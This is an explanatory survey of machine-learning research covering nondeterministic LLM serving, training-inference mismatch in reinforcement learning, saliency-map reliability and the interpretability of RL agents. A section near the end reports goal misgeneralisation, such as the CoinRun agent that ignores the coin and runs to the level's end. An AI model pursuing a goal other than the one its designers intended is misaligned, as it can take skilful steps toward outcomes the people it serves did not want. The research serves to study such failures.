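Fine detail is the least stable across retraining. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) repeated the experiment with two separate sets of 100,000 faces and confirmed that the networks agree when they start from pure noise. They then added a little noise to real photographs and compared the directions in which the two networks changed them. At the lowest noise level, a thousandth of the full brightness range, the cosine similarity was only 0.55. Wang and colleagues found that separately trained networks need more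 training data to agree on fine detail than on broad structure.

Someone generating a portrait may never notice such differences. They matter more when a hospital uses a diffusion model to clean up a slightly noisy scan, because the aim is then to recover small details. Pavlova and Wei found that their networks were also poor at removing slight noise. Below a noise level of about 0.05, denoising moved the picture further from the original.

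## Repeated prompts to language models, and the effect on their training

People who send a chatbot the same prompt twice usually get two different answers. Most of this variation comes from deliberate sampling. But hosted models also vary under greedy decoding, which involves no random draws. This unintended variation is a failure of output determinism in a frozen model, and it can disrupt reinforcement learning.

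### Repeating prompts to hosted models

In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Ouyang and colleagues studied the problem in code it had written. In 2024, Atil and colleagues repeated test questions to several hosted models at temperature zero. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Atil's team saw variation in every hosted model they tried, with a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes possible from the repeated runs.

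Those are extremes, and two ordinary runs differ by less. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against deterministic output, cites the same work as evidence that accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between runs. The paper adds that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, were often much more stable than the wording around them.

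When a company's model gives different outputs for the same prompt, outsiders can't easily find the cause, because the company may have changed the model or the hardware between requests. OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. Researchers had to run models on their own machines to isolate the cause.

### How number formats and hardware change the answers

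In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They ran each setup in three number formats. BF16, the usual format for language models, keeps 8 significant binary digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps 11 digits, and FP32 keeps 24.

The table shows how much the results varied between setups on the 30 problems of the AIME mathematics competition. The first two models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

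| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 (points) | In FP16 | In FP32 | Standard deviation of answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

If every answer to the 30 problems were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of the score would be 9.1 points. Changing the hardware and batch size therefore moved the first model's score about as much as random sampling could have. Reasoning models are more sensitive to such changes partly because they write more. Yuan and colleagues let them produce up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two, and each additional token is another chance for two runs to diverge.

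Scores on larger tests show little of this variation. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, over 90% of the first model's BF16 answers differed between setups at some point in the text, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. In FP32, only 2.2% of the answers differed. Retrained image classifiers similarly have steady total scores even though their individual answers change.

FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting each one to 32 bits just before using it. This method kept the share of differing answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

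Their evidence is weaker for scores that average many randomly sampled answers. With 16 answers per AIME problem, the first model's average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups, which fell to 0.4 with 64 answers. New random draws alone could produce spreads of up to 2.3 points with 16 answers and 1.1 with 64. Changing the hardware therefore affects these averages no more than changing the seed does, and averaging more answers reduces both effects.

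Many published comparisons average over too few runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the 2025 study of sampling seeds mentioned earlier, Hochlehnert and colleagues argue that many reported gains come partly from unfair comparisons and unreported variance. The small size of the AIME test makes this plausible. If two equally good models each solve 30% of the problems on average and each gets one attempt, the difference between their scores can have a standard deviation of nearly 12 points, so a reported gain of 10 points could easily be luck. With 64 attempts per problem, the standard deviation drops to about 1.5 points. The same gain would then be far outside sampling noise, though it might still depend on a lucky training seed.

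### How other people's requests change an answer

Yuan and colleagues explain the variation by parallel processors finishing in a different order, the explanation that Thinking Machines found incomplete. Horace He, who wrote the company's essay with colleagues, traces the variation users see mainly to batch size, which Yuan and colleagues had varied on purpose. It works like this:

1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes from moment to moment as requests arrive and finish.
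2. The GPU software picks the fastest way to divide up each sum, and the fastest way depends on the batch size.
3. A different division means a different order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result.
4. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the change can put the other one first.
5. The program adds that token to the text, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on it.

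A small sum illustrates the second and third steps. Suppose a server keeps three significant digits and has to add 1, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. When the server is quiet, it has spare processors and splits the sum between two of them. One computes 1 + 0.004, which rounds to 1.00, and the other computes 0.004 + 0.004, which is 0.008. Their total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. When the server is busy, one processor adds all the numbers from left to right. Each 0.004 is lost to rounding when it is added to 1, so the result is 1.00.

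The server's computation is deterministic, so if exactly the same requests arrived in the same batches, every user would get the same answer again. But users can't control or see the other requests. The same arithmetic affects an image classifier that processes photographs in batches. When two labels are nearly tied, it can change the label of that photograph, but there is no later text for the change to affect, as there is in a language model.

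Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. In one setup, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it output "know". In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, and it output "have". The figures fit a single rounding step. A model computes a score for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. One such step multiplies the odds between two tokens by e^0.125, or 1.133, which is the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. Lowering the score of "know" by one step therefore produces the tie.

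To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical after the team replaced the routines for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size.

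Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through a smaller model one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second, and compared the texts position by position. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and some answers of 512 tokens matched completely. After the first difference, the next one usually followed almost at once. This is little evidence about whether the meaning changes, because one extra word would shift everything after it and make two nearly identical answers look unrelated.

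Batch size is only one of the conditions that an operator must hold constant. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results from runs with the same GPU type, software versions, number format and split of the model across GPUs. *Vosti* (2026) adds that invariant arithmetic is not enough if the serving software feeds it different inputs, for instance by cutting a long prompt into different pieces or by reusing stored results in one run and recomputing them in another.

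### What deterministic serving costs

The first version of the fix was slow. In Thinking Machines' test, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with the normal software, 55 seconds with the new routines, and 42 seconds after the company improved one of them. Two widely used serving programs soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced it for SGLang within weeks, and vLLM now also has a batch-invariant mode.

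Measurements from 2026 show how much these modes can slow a model down. Gond and colleagues generated 931 tokens per second when serving 11 requests at once with SGLang. When just one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode cut throughput by up to 74% on large models. In one of their tests, the time to generate the next token for a batch of 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

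Much of this slowdown occurs because little work has gone into the routines. Gond and colleagues measured a batch-invariant matrix multiplication at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the chip maker's own version. They attribute the gap partly to newer chip features that the batch-invariant version does not use. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 wrote their own routines for both training and serving. Their technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal and gives debugging and consistent training as the reasons for writing them.

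Other teams get determinism while keeping the fast routines. Gond and colleagues generate text normally, then recheck it in blocks of fixed size and go back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of requests needed no backtracking, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad every later batch to 256 places with dummy entries so that the software always divides the work the same way. This was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers, since a server with only one real request would still do the work of 256. *Detent* (2026) describes a third approach, which stops the batch from affecting the choice of routine, and its developers report close to normal speed.

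In January, Gond and colleagues wrote that people mostly used deterministic serving for debugging and verification. DeepSeek's decision to build it into a leading model suggests that this is changing, at least among companies that train their own models and have another reason to want determinism.

### Why reinforcement learning needs two programs to agree

That other reason is reinforcement learning. A developer who trains a language model with rewards normally uses two programs with the same weights. A fast one, the generator, writes the answers, and another, the trainer, computes how to change the weights. They use different routines, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. The usual formula for the update assumes that the answers came from the trainer's own probabilities:

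∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)], with the answers y drawn from π.

Here π(y) is the probability the trainer gives to answer y, and R(y) is the reward. In practice the answers come from the generator's probabilities μ, so the average is wrong.

Suppose answers A and B both earn a reward of 1. The trainer computes a probability of 50% for each, but the generator produces A 52% of the time. Each A raises the model's score for A by 0.5 and each B lowers it by 0.5. The average change should be zero because the answers are equally good, but it is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. If both answers earned −1, the average change would be −0.02. After the update, the generator receives the new weights but still rounds differently from the trainer, so the next update has a similar error.

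Developers usually subtract the average reward for a prompt, which would remove the error in this example but not in longer answers. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that partway through an answer, the expected reward is above the prompt's average if the answer is on its way to a correct solution, and below it if the answer has gone wrong. The error therefore remains at the points from which the model learns most.

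When Thinking Machines trained a model without correcting for differences between the generator and the trainer, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the team made the two agree to the last bit.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a more thorough test. It introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM while keeping the rest of the training the same. For a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, the average reward on new problems peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.067 with vLLM, but rose to 0.534 with VeXact. A smaller model trained by another method also collapsed with vLLM and stayed stable with VeXact, and two further seeds gave the same result.

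Supervised learning does not have this problem, because its training examples come from a file rather than a second program. Reinforcement learning of language models is more sensitive to rounding in this respect, because it uses two programs that can disagree. The same mismatch explains the failures described earlier, in which two of eight models learned only the selfish move. A developer can remove the mismatch by making the two programs agree.

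### Remedies and how well they work

Exact agreement is the most direct remedy, but it requires the slower routines. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend a much faster alternative, which is to switch both programs from BF16 to FP16. FP16's three extra binary digits of precision reduced the mismatch over a whole answer by a factor of about 24. They tested the change on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could already solve in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound training method ought to reach nearly 100% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% with FP16. With BF16 and no correction, it peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed.

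Most other remedies correct the update without removing the mismatch. Importance weighting multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). In the example above, A's contribution is multiplied by 0.50/0.52 and B's by 0.50/0.48, so the two pushes cancel as they should. But the ratio for a long answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the answer gets a weight of about 21,000 and outweighs the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap the weights or discard answers with extreme ones, and accept some remaining error.

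In the tests by Qi and colleagues, capping the weight of each token only delayed the collapse. Discarding whole answers with extreme weights kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and stopped improving at 95%. These corrections also increased the compute needed for training by about 25%. They did better in the VeXact experiments, where capping token weights and discarding answers together came close to the exact reference.

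In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared remedies on three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. They noticed that a disagreement of a given size in log-odds changes the ratio a lot for an improbable token and hardly at all for a probable one. They therefore cap the ratio at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability for the token. The cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.23 for one with a probability of 90%. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

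| Model | No correction | FP16 | Same cap for every token | Cap that depends on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 0.4 | 31.4 ± 2.5 | 34.8 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 ± 1.1 | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 36.0 ± 0.5 | 37.2 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 69.1 ± 0.3 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |

The new cap is clearly better than no correction on the first model. On the second, three seeds are too few to be sure that it is better. The constant 2.3 also matters, as other positive values gave the first model between 32.5 and 34.1.

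FP16 made almost no difference here, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Qi and colleagues, who saw gains on a mixture-of-experts model too. One likely reason is that these models route each token through only some of their sub-networks, so a tiny numerical difference can send a token through a different sub-network and cause an error much larger than rounding. FP16 makes such switches rarer but cannot rule them out. Qi and colleagues also combined FP16 with importance weighting on their mixture-of-experts model. None of the uncorrected runs in the table collapsed, so there was less for FP16 to fix.

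The best remedy also depends on the source of the mismatch. To save time, many developers let the generator use old weights while the trainer continues updating the model, which adds a second source of mismatch besides rounding. Li and colleagues studied the two separately on a small model. When the generator used low-precision numbers, subtracting the average push caused by the mismatch raised accuracy from 26.4% to 46.5%, the same as with no mismatch. When the generator used old weights, the same correction reached only 12.2%, and adding importance weights raised accuracy to 32.0%.

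*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training becomes unstable and is not a fixed numerical flaw. Its remedy is to reduce the step size when answers suddenly get longer. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. Li and colleagues found that the part due to rounding stayed about the same, but they trained for only 40 steps and chose runs that had not collapsed. Both accounts may be right, since rounding could start the mismatch and training could make it worse. Still, removing the rounding difference was enough to prevent collapse in the VeXact runs.

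### The case against deterministic output

Joshi and colleagues think that the pursuit of determinism is a mistake. A language model represents a range of possible answers with different probabilities, they argue, and a single fixed answer per prompt hides that range. They report four kinds of harm:

- Tests with one answer per prompt make models look more reliable than they are, because the same models often fail when someone rewords the prompt.
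- Some abilities that show up in sampled answers disappear from the scores under greedy decoding.
- Methods that compare several attempts at a problem stop working well.
- Rare but dangerous answers go unnoticed.

If a model solves a yes-or-no problem in 60% of independent attempts, a majority vote over 11 attempts is right about 75% of the time, but 11 identical greedy answers are no more accurate than one. If a model has a 1% probability of giving a dangerous answer to some prompt, greedy decoding may never produce that answer, whereas 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

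These are good reasons to sample many answers when testing a model, but they don't justify letting the order of additions depend on how busy a server is. The system by Zhao and colleagues can reproduce both greedy and randomly sampled answers because each request has its own seed. A tester can run 300 seeds, see the full range of answers, and replay the dangerous one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from accidental variation at the start of their paper, but their evidence of harm concerns the loss of deliberate sampling, and the software fixes remove only accidental variation.

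Accidental variation is also a poor guide to a model's range of answers. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, rounding will almost never reverse their order, and repeated greedy answers would make the model look certain. If the two are nearly tied, the mix of answers depends on other users' requests.

Joshi and colleagues are more convincing about what to aim for. They distinguish identical output from two weaker goals: keeping the probabilities of different answers the same across machines and loads, and keeping the meaning of the answers the same. A company that offers a chatbot with random sampling needs these two more than identical output. Their point about reworded prompts also applies to a deterministic image classifier, which may give a different label when the camera moves slightly.

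## Looking inside image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents

Another part of the argument for favouring supervised networks is that engineers can inspect them but cannot inspect trained agents. A common tool for inspection is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that mattered most to the output, as in the Grad-CAM heatmaps described earlier. Researchers use these maps for both classifiers and agents, so the results for classifiers give a baseline for judging the results for agents.

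### How a saliency map works

The simplest saliency maps use a gradient that measures how the score for one class, such as "dog", changes with each pixel. The weights stay fixed, whereas training uses a gradient with respect to the weights to update them. Pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map.

If a model scores two-pixel images as 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the gradient is (3, −0.5) for every image, so a gradient map marks the first pixel. Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. For an image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 4, this gives 0 and −2, so the map marks the second pixel. Both calculations are correct, but the first shows which pixel would change the score most if altered slightly, while the second shows how much each pixel contributes to the current score. Someone who sees only the map may not know which of the two it shows.

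### Maps that survived the loss of the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should ruin any explanation of its decisions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception V3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception V3's weights in 17 stages, starting at the output, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original.

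When layers of the network were randomized, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomized. Combining it with Grad-CAM did too.

For two methods that multiply the gradient by the input, or do something close to it, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. The bird remained visible because of the multiplication. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the gradient is. Even a random gradient therefore produces a picture in the shape of the digit.

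In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model, produces images much like some saliency maps.

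*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, reporting that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network. When an image contains a single object, a good map and a mere outline may look alike, so the original test may have been too harsh on some methods. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map for a network is.

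*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and reports that the classifier's maps changed greatly when the weights were random. But passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM also passed, yet in the German study it placed the evidence for a cat on some paws.

All these classifiers were supervised, and the researchers had access to every weight, but this wasn't enough for them to know which explanations to trust. Some convincing pictures showed almost nothing about what the network had learned. Supervised training does not make a network transparent in the sense the defence requires.

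### What an agent's actions add

An agent acts in sequences, so the reason for one action may lie several steps ahead. A chess program, for example, may give up a piece because of a position it predicts six moves later. A saliency map of the current board can highlight the piece, but it doesn't show that later position.

Rewards also complicate explanations of an agent's behavior. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that methods that explain only an agent's choice of action explain the network rather than the agent. If moving left and moving right earn the same reward, a map showing why the network chose left may highlight details irrelevant to the task.

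An agent can also earn a high reward during training while learning a goal its designers did not intend, so an engineer has to find out what the agent is pursuing as well as what it responds to.

### Testing explanations of game agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain RL agents. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that made claims based on saliency maps, with 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

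They then tested three explanations on agents that played two Atari games. In the versions they used, an experimenter can move objects or change the score, then see how the map changes and how the agent responds. Both games were deterministic, which made the agents' choices easier to interpret.

The first explanation Atrey and colleagues tested was a famous one about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the top layers. Saliency maps often highlight the area around such a "tunnel", which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. The researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the map should have highlighted the tunnel about as strongly in its new place. Instead, the highlighting grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger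 when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

The second test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score, so the experimenters froze it, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Over 50 samples of 1,000 steps, these changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to what it was in the unmodified game. The agent's play depended on the displayed score, but the maps gave little indication of how.

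The last explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies, so distance had practically no effect on saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them. Part of the problem may be how people interpret the maps. The Breakout agent may have learned a habit tied to one part of the screen, in which case the map was accurate and "it aims at tunnels" was the wrong interpretation. The study does not show that agents are harder to explain than classifiers, because it tested no classifiers, and Adebayo and colleagues had already found serious faults in saliency maps of supervised networks.

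### Clearer features from more varied levels

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues made more progress interpreting an agent for CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random. The agent's feed-forward network had five convolutional layers. From each screen, it computed a probability for each possible action and an estimate of future reward.

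The researchers grouped the activity in the third layer into a few features and traced how each one affected the estimate. Several features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. This let them explain individual mistakes. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

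To test their interpretation of the network, the researchers edited its weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, then ran it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed. But when they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit therefore caused only about 39% of the increase that invisible buzzsaws did, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

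The features were clear only when the agent had trained on many different levels. Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels, training two agents at each of seven settings. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense, and the table shows the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
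| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that an agent trained on only 100 levels can memorise them, for instance by using background objects to tell how far it has got. An agent trained on 100,000 levels has to recognise the hazards themselves.

The judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis highly unproven. Still, the average share of interpretable features ranged from 13% to 85% across these agents, all of which learned by RL, so that training method alone does little to predict how interpretable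 a network will be.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun to study what goal an agent learns. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

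Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned.

A test score can hide the problem because the coin often lies on the agent's way, so the agent can collect it without aiming for it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

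Langosco and colleagues also separately examined their agent's critic, which estimates future reward, and its actor, which chooses actions. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor ran on through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right, so someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behavior.

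Other games gave similar results:

- An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

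The behaviour was consistent across several training seeds, so comparing training runs would not have revealed the problem. Testing whether the agent's outputs were deterministic would not have revealed it either, because a deterministic agent can run past the coin every time. These agents also used feed-forward networks.

The CoinRun training levels had different layouts but always put the coin in the same position. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

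This limits how much readable features can reassure an engineer. The agent that Hilton and colleagues studied also trained with the coin at the end of the level. Its network had a feature for coins, but that alone does not show that the agent would have gone to a coin placed elsewhere.

Supervised models have a similar problem. McCoy and colleagues found language models that did well on the usual test by matching words. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the parallel but argue that the consequences can be worse in RL. A capable agent with the wrong goal can take many skilful steps towards a bad outcome, whereas a classifier that relies on the wrong feature gives a wrong label.

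### Finding and changing a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, investigated whether an agent's future actions can be read from its network. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no separate model of the game to look ahead with.

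The experimenters used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe took the 32 numbers at the matching position in one layer and predicted whether a box would later leave that square and, if so, in which direction. Another probe did the same for the agent's own movements. Each probe had only 160 parameters, too few to compute a solution by itself. The experimenters trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network must have contained information about its future moves.

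When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed when the first route was blocked. When the experimenters made the agent wait for five moves before starting, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. For each possible prediction k, such as "never" or "down", the probe had learned a list of weights wₖ. The experimenters added this list to the network's numbers g at a chosen square:

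g′ = g + wₖ.

They added "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. The change counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each type, averaged over five probes, with random lists of similar size for comparison.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, learned weights | Agent's route, random | Box's route, learned weights | Box's route, random |
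|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random lists varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so some arbitrary disturbances also drove the agent off the short route. The learned weights worked much more often and varied by no more than 2.4 points. The experiment is better evidence than a saliency map can provide, because the experimenters predicted what the agent would do and then caused it.

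The 200 levels were rotated and reflected versions of 25 designs, so they amount to fewer than 200 independent tests. Sokoban also suits the method, because each position in the network corresponds to a square on the board and the researchers could guess which concepts to look for. They report similar evidence from a second game and another type of network, but say it is still an open question whether agents in general learn to plan.

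The network was recurrent, meaning it fed its earlier results back into later computations. Researchers could read its plans and redirect them, even though a standard limited to supervised feed-forward networks would exclude it on both counts.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers. A network can therefore develop concepts that people recognise without learning from human answers.

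Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search. Let z⁺ be the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a worse one. They looked for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

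v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Such a v stands for something that the preferred line has more of throughout. The method therefore deals with the problem that a move's reason may lie several moves ahead.

Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts because they could not teach them to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games too well, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

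Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, and the largest gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

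The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. Even with the larger error, the gain is unlikely to be pure chance. Its cause is less certain, because no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The researchers did make this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from the concept positions than from random ones.

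One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White can sacrifice the queen for an advantage only because that pawn has moved.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or descriptions, and the researchers say their own descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete. The grandmasters thus learned to predict some of AlphaZero's choices, which is valuable but falls well short of understanding how the network evaluates a position.

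### The missing comparison

These experiments show that researchers can inspect RL networks. RL networks may still be harder to inspect than supervised networks, but none of the studies described here trained the same network with both methods and compared how well people could interpret the results.

The most direct contrast comes from Hilton and colleagues, who tried feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image until it strongly activates a chosen part of a network. This can produce recognisable patterns for GoogLeNet, a supervised classifier trained on ImageNet, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun agent it produced only clouds of colour. However, the two networks also had different designs, and GoogLeNet learned from varied photographs while the agent learned from a simple game. The researchers attribute the agent's result to the game, which can be played using crude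 visual shortcuts.

A network's design affects what it learns, even when the kind of training stays the same. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to survive in a simulated world and found that different network designs learned different representations and strategies. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares three networks that learned Breakout. In one with fewer layers, the maps began to mark the ball and paddle about five training periods later than in the standard design, but eventually marked the tunnel more strongly.

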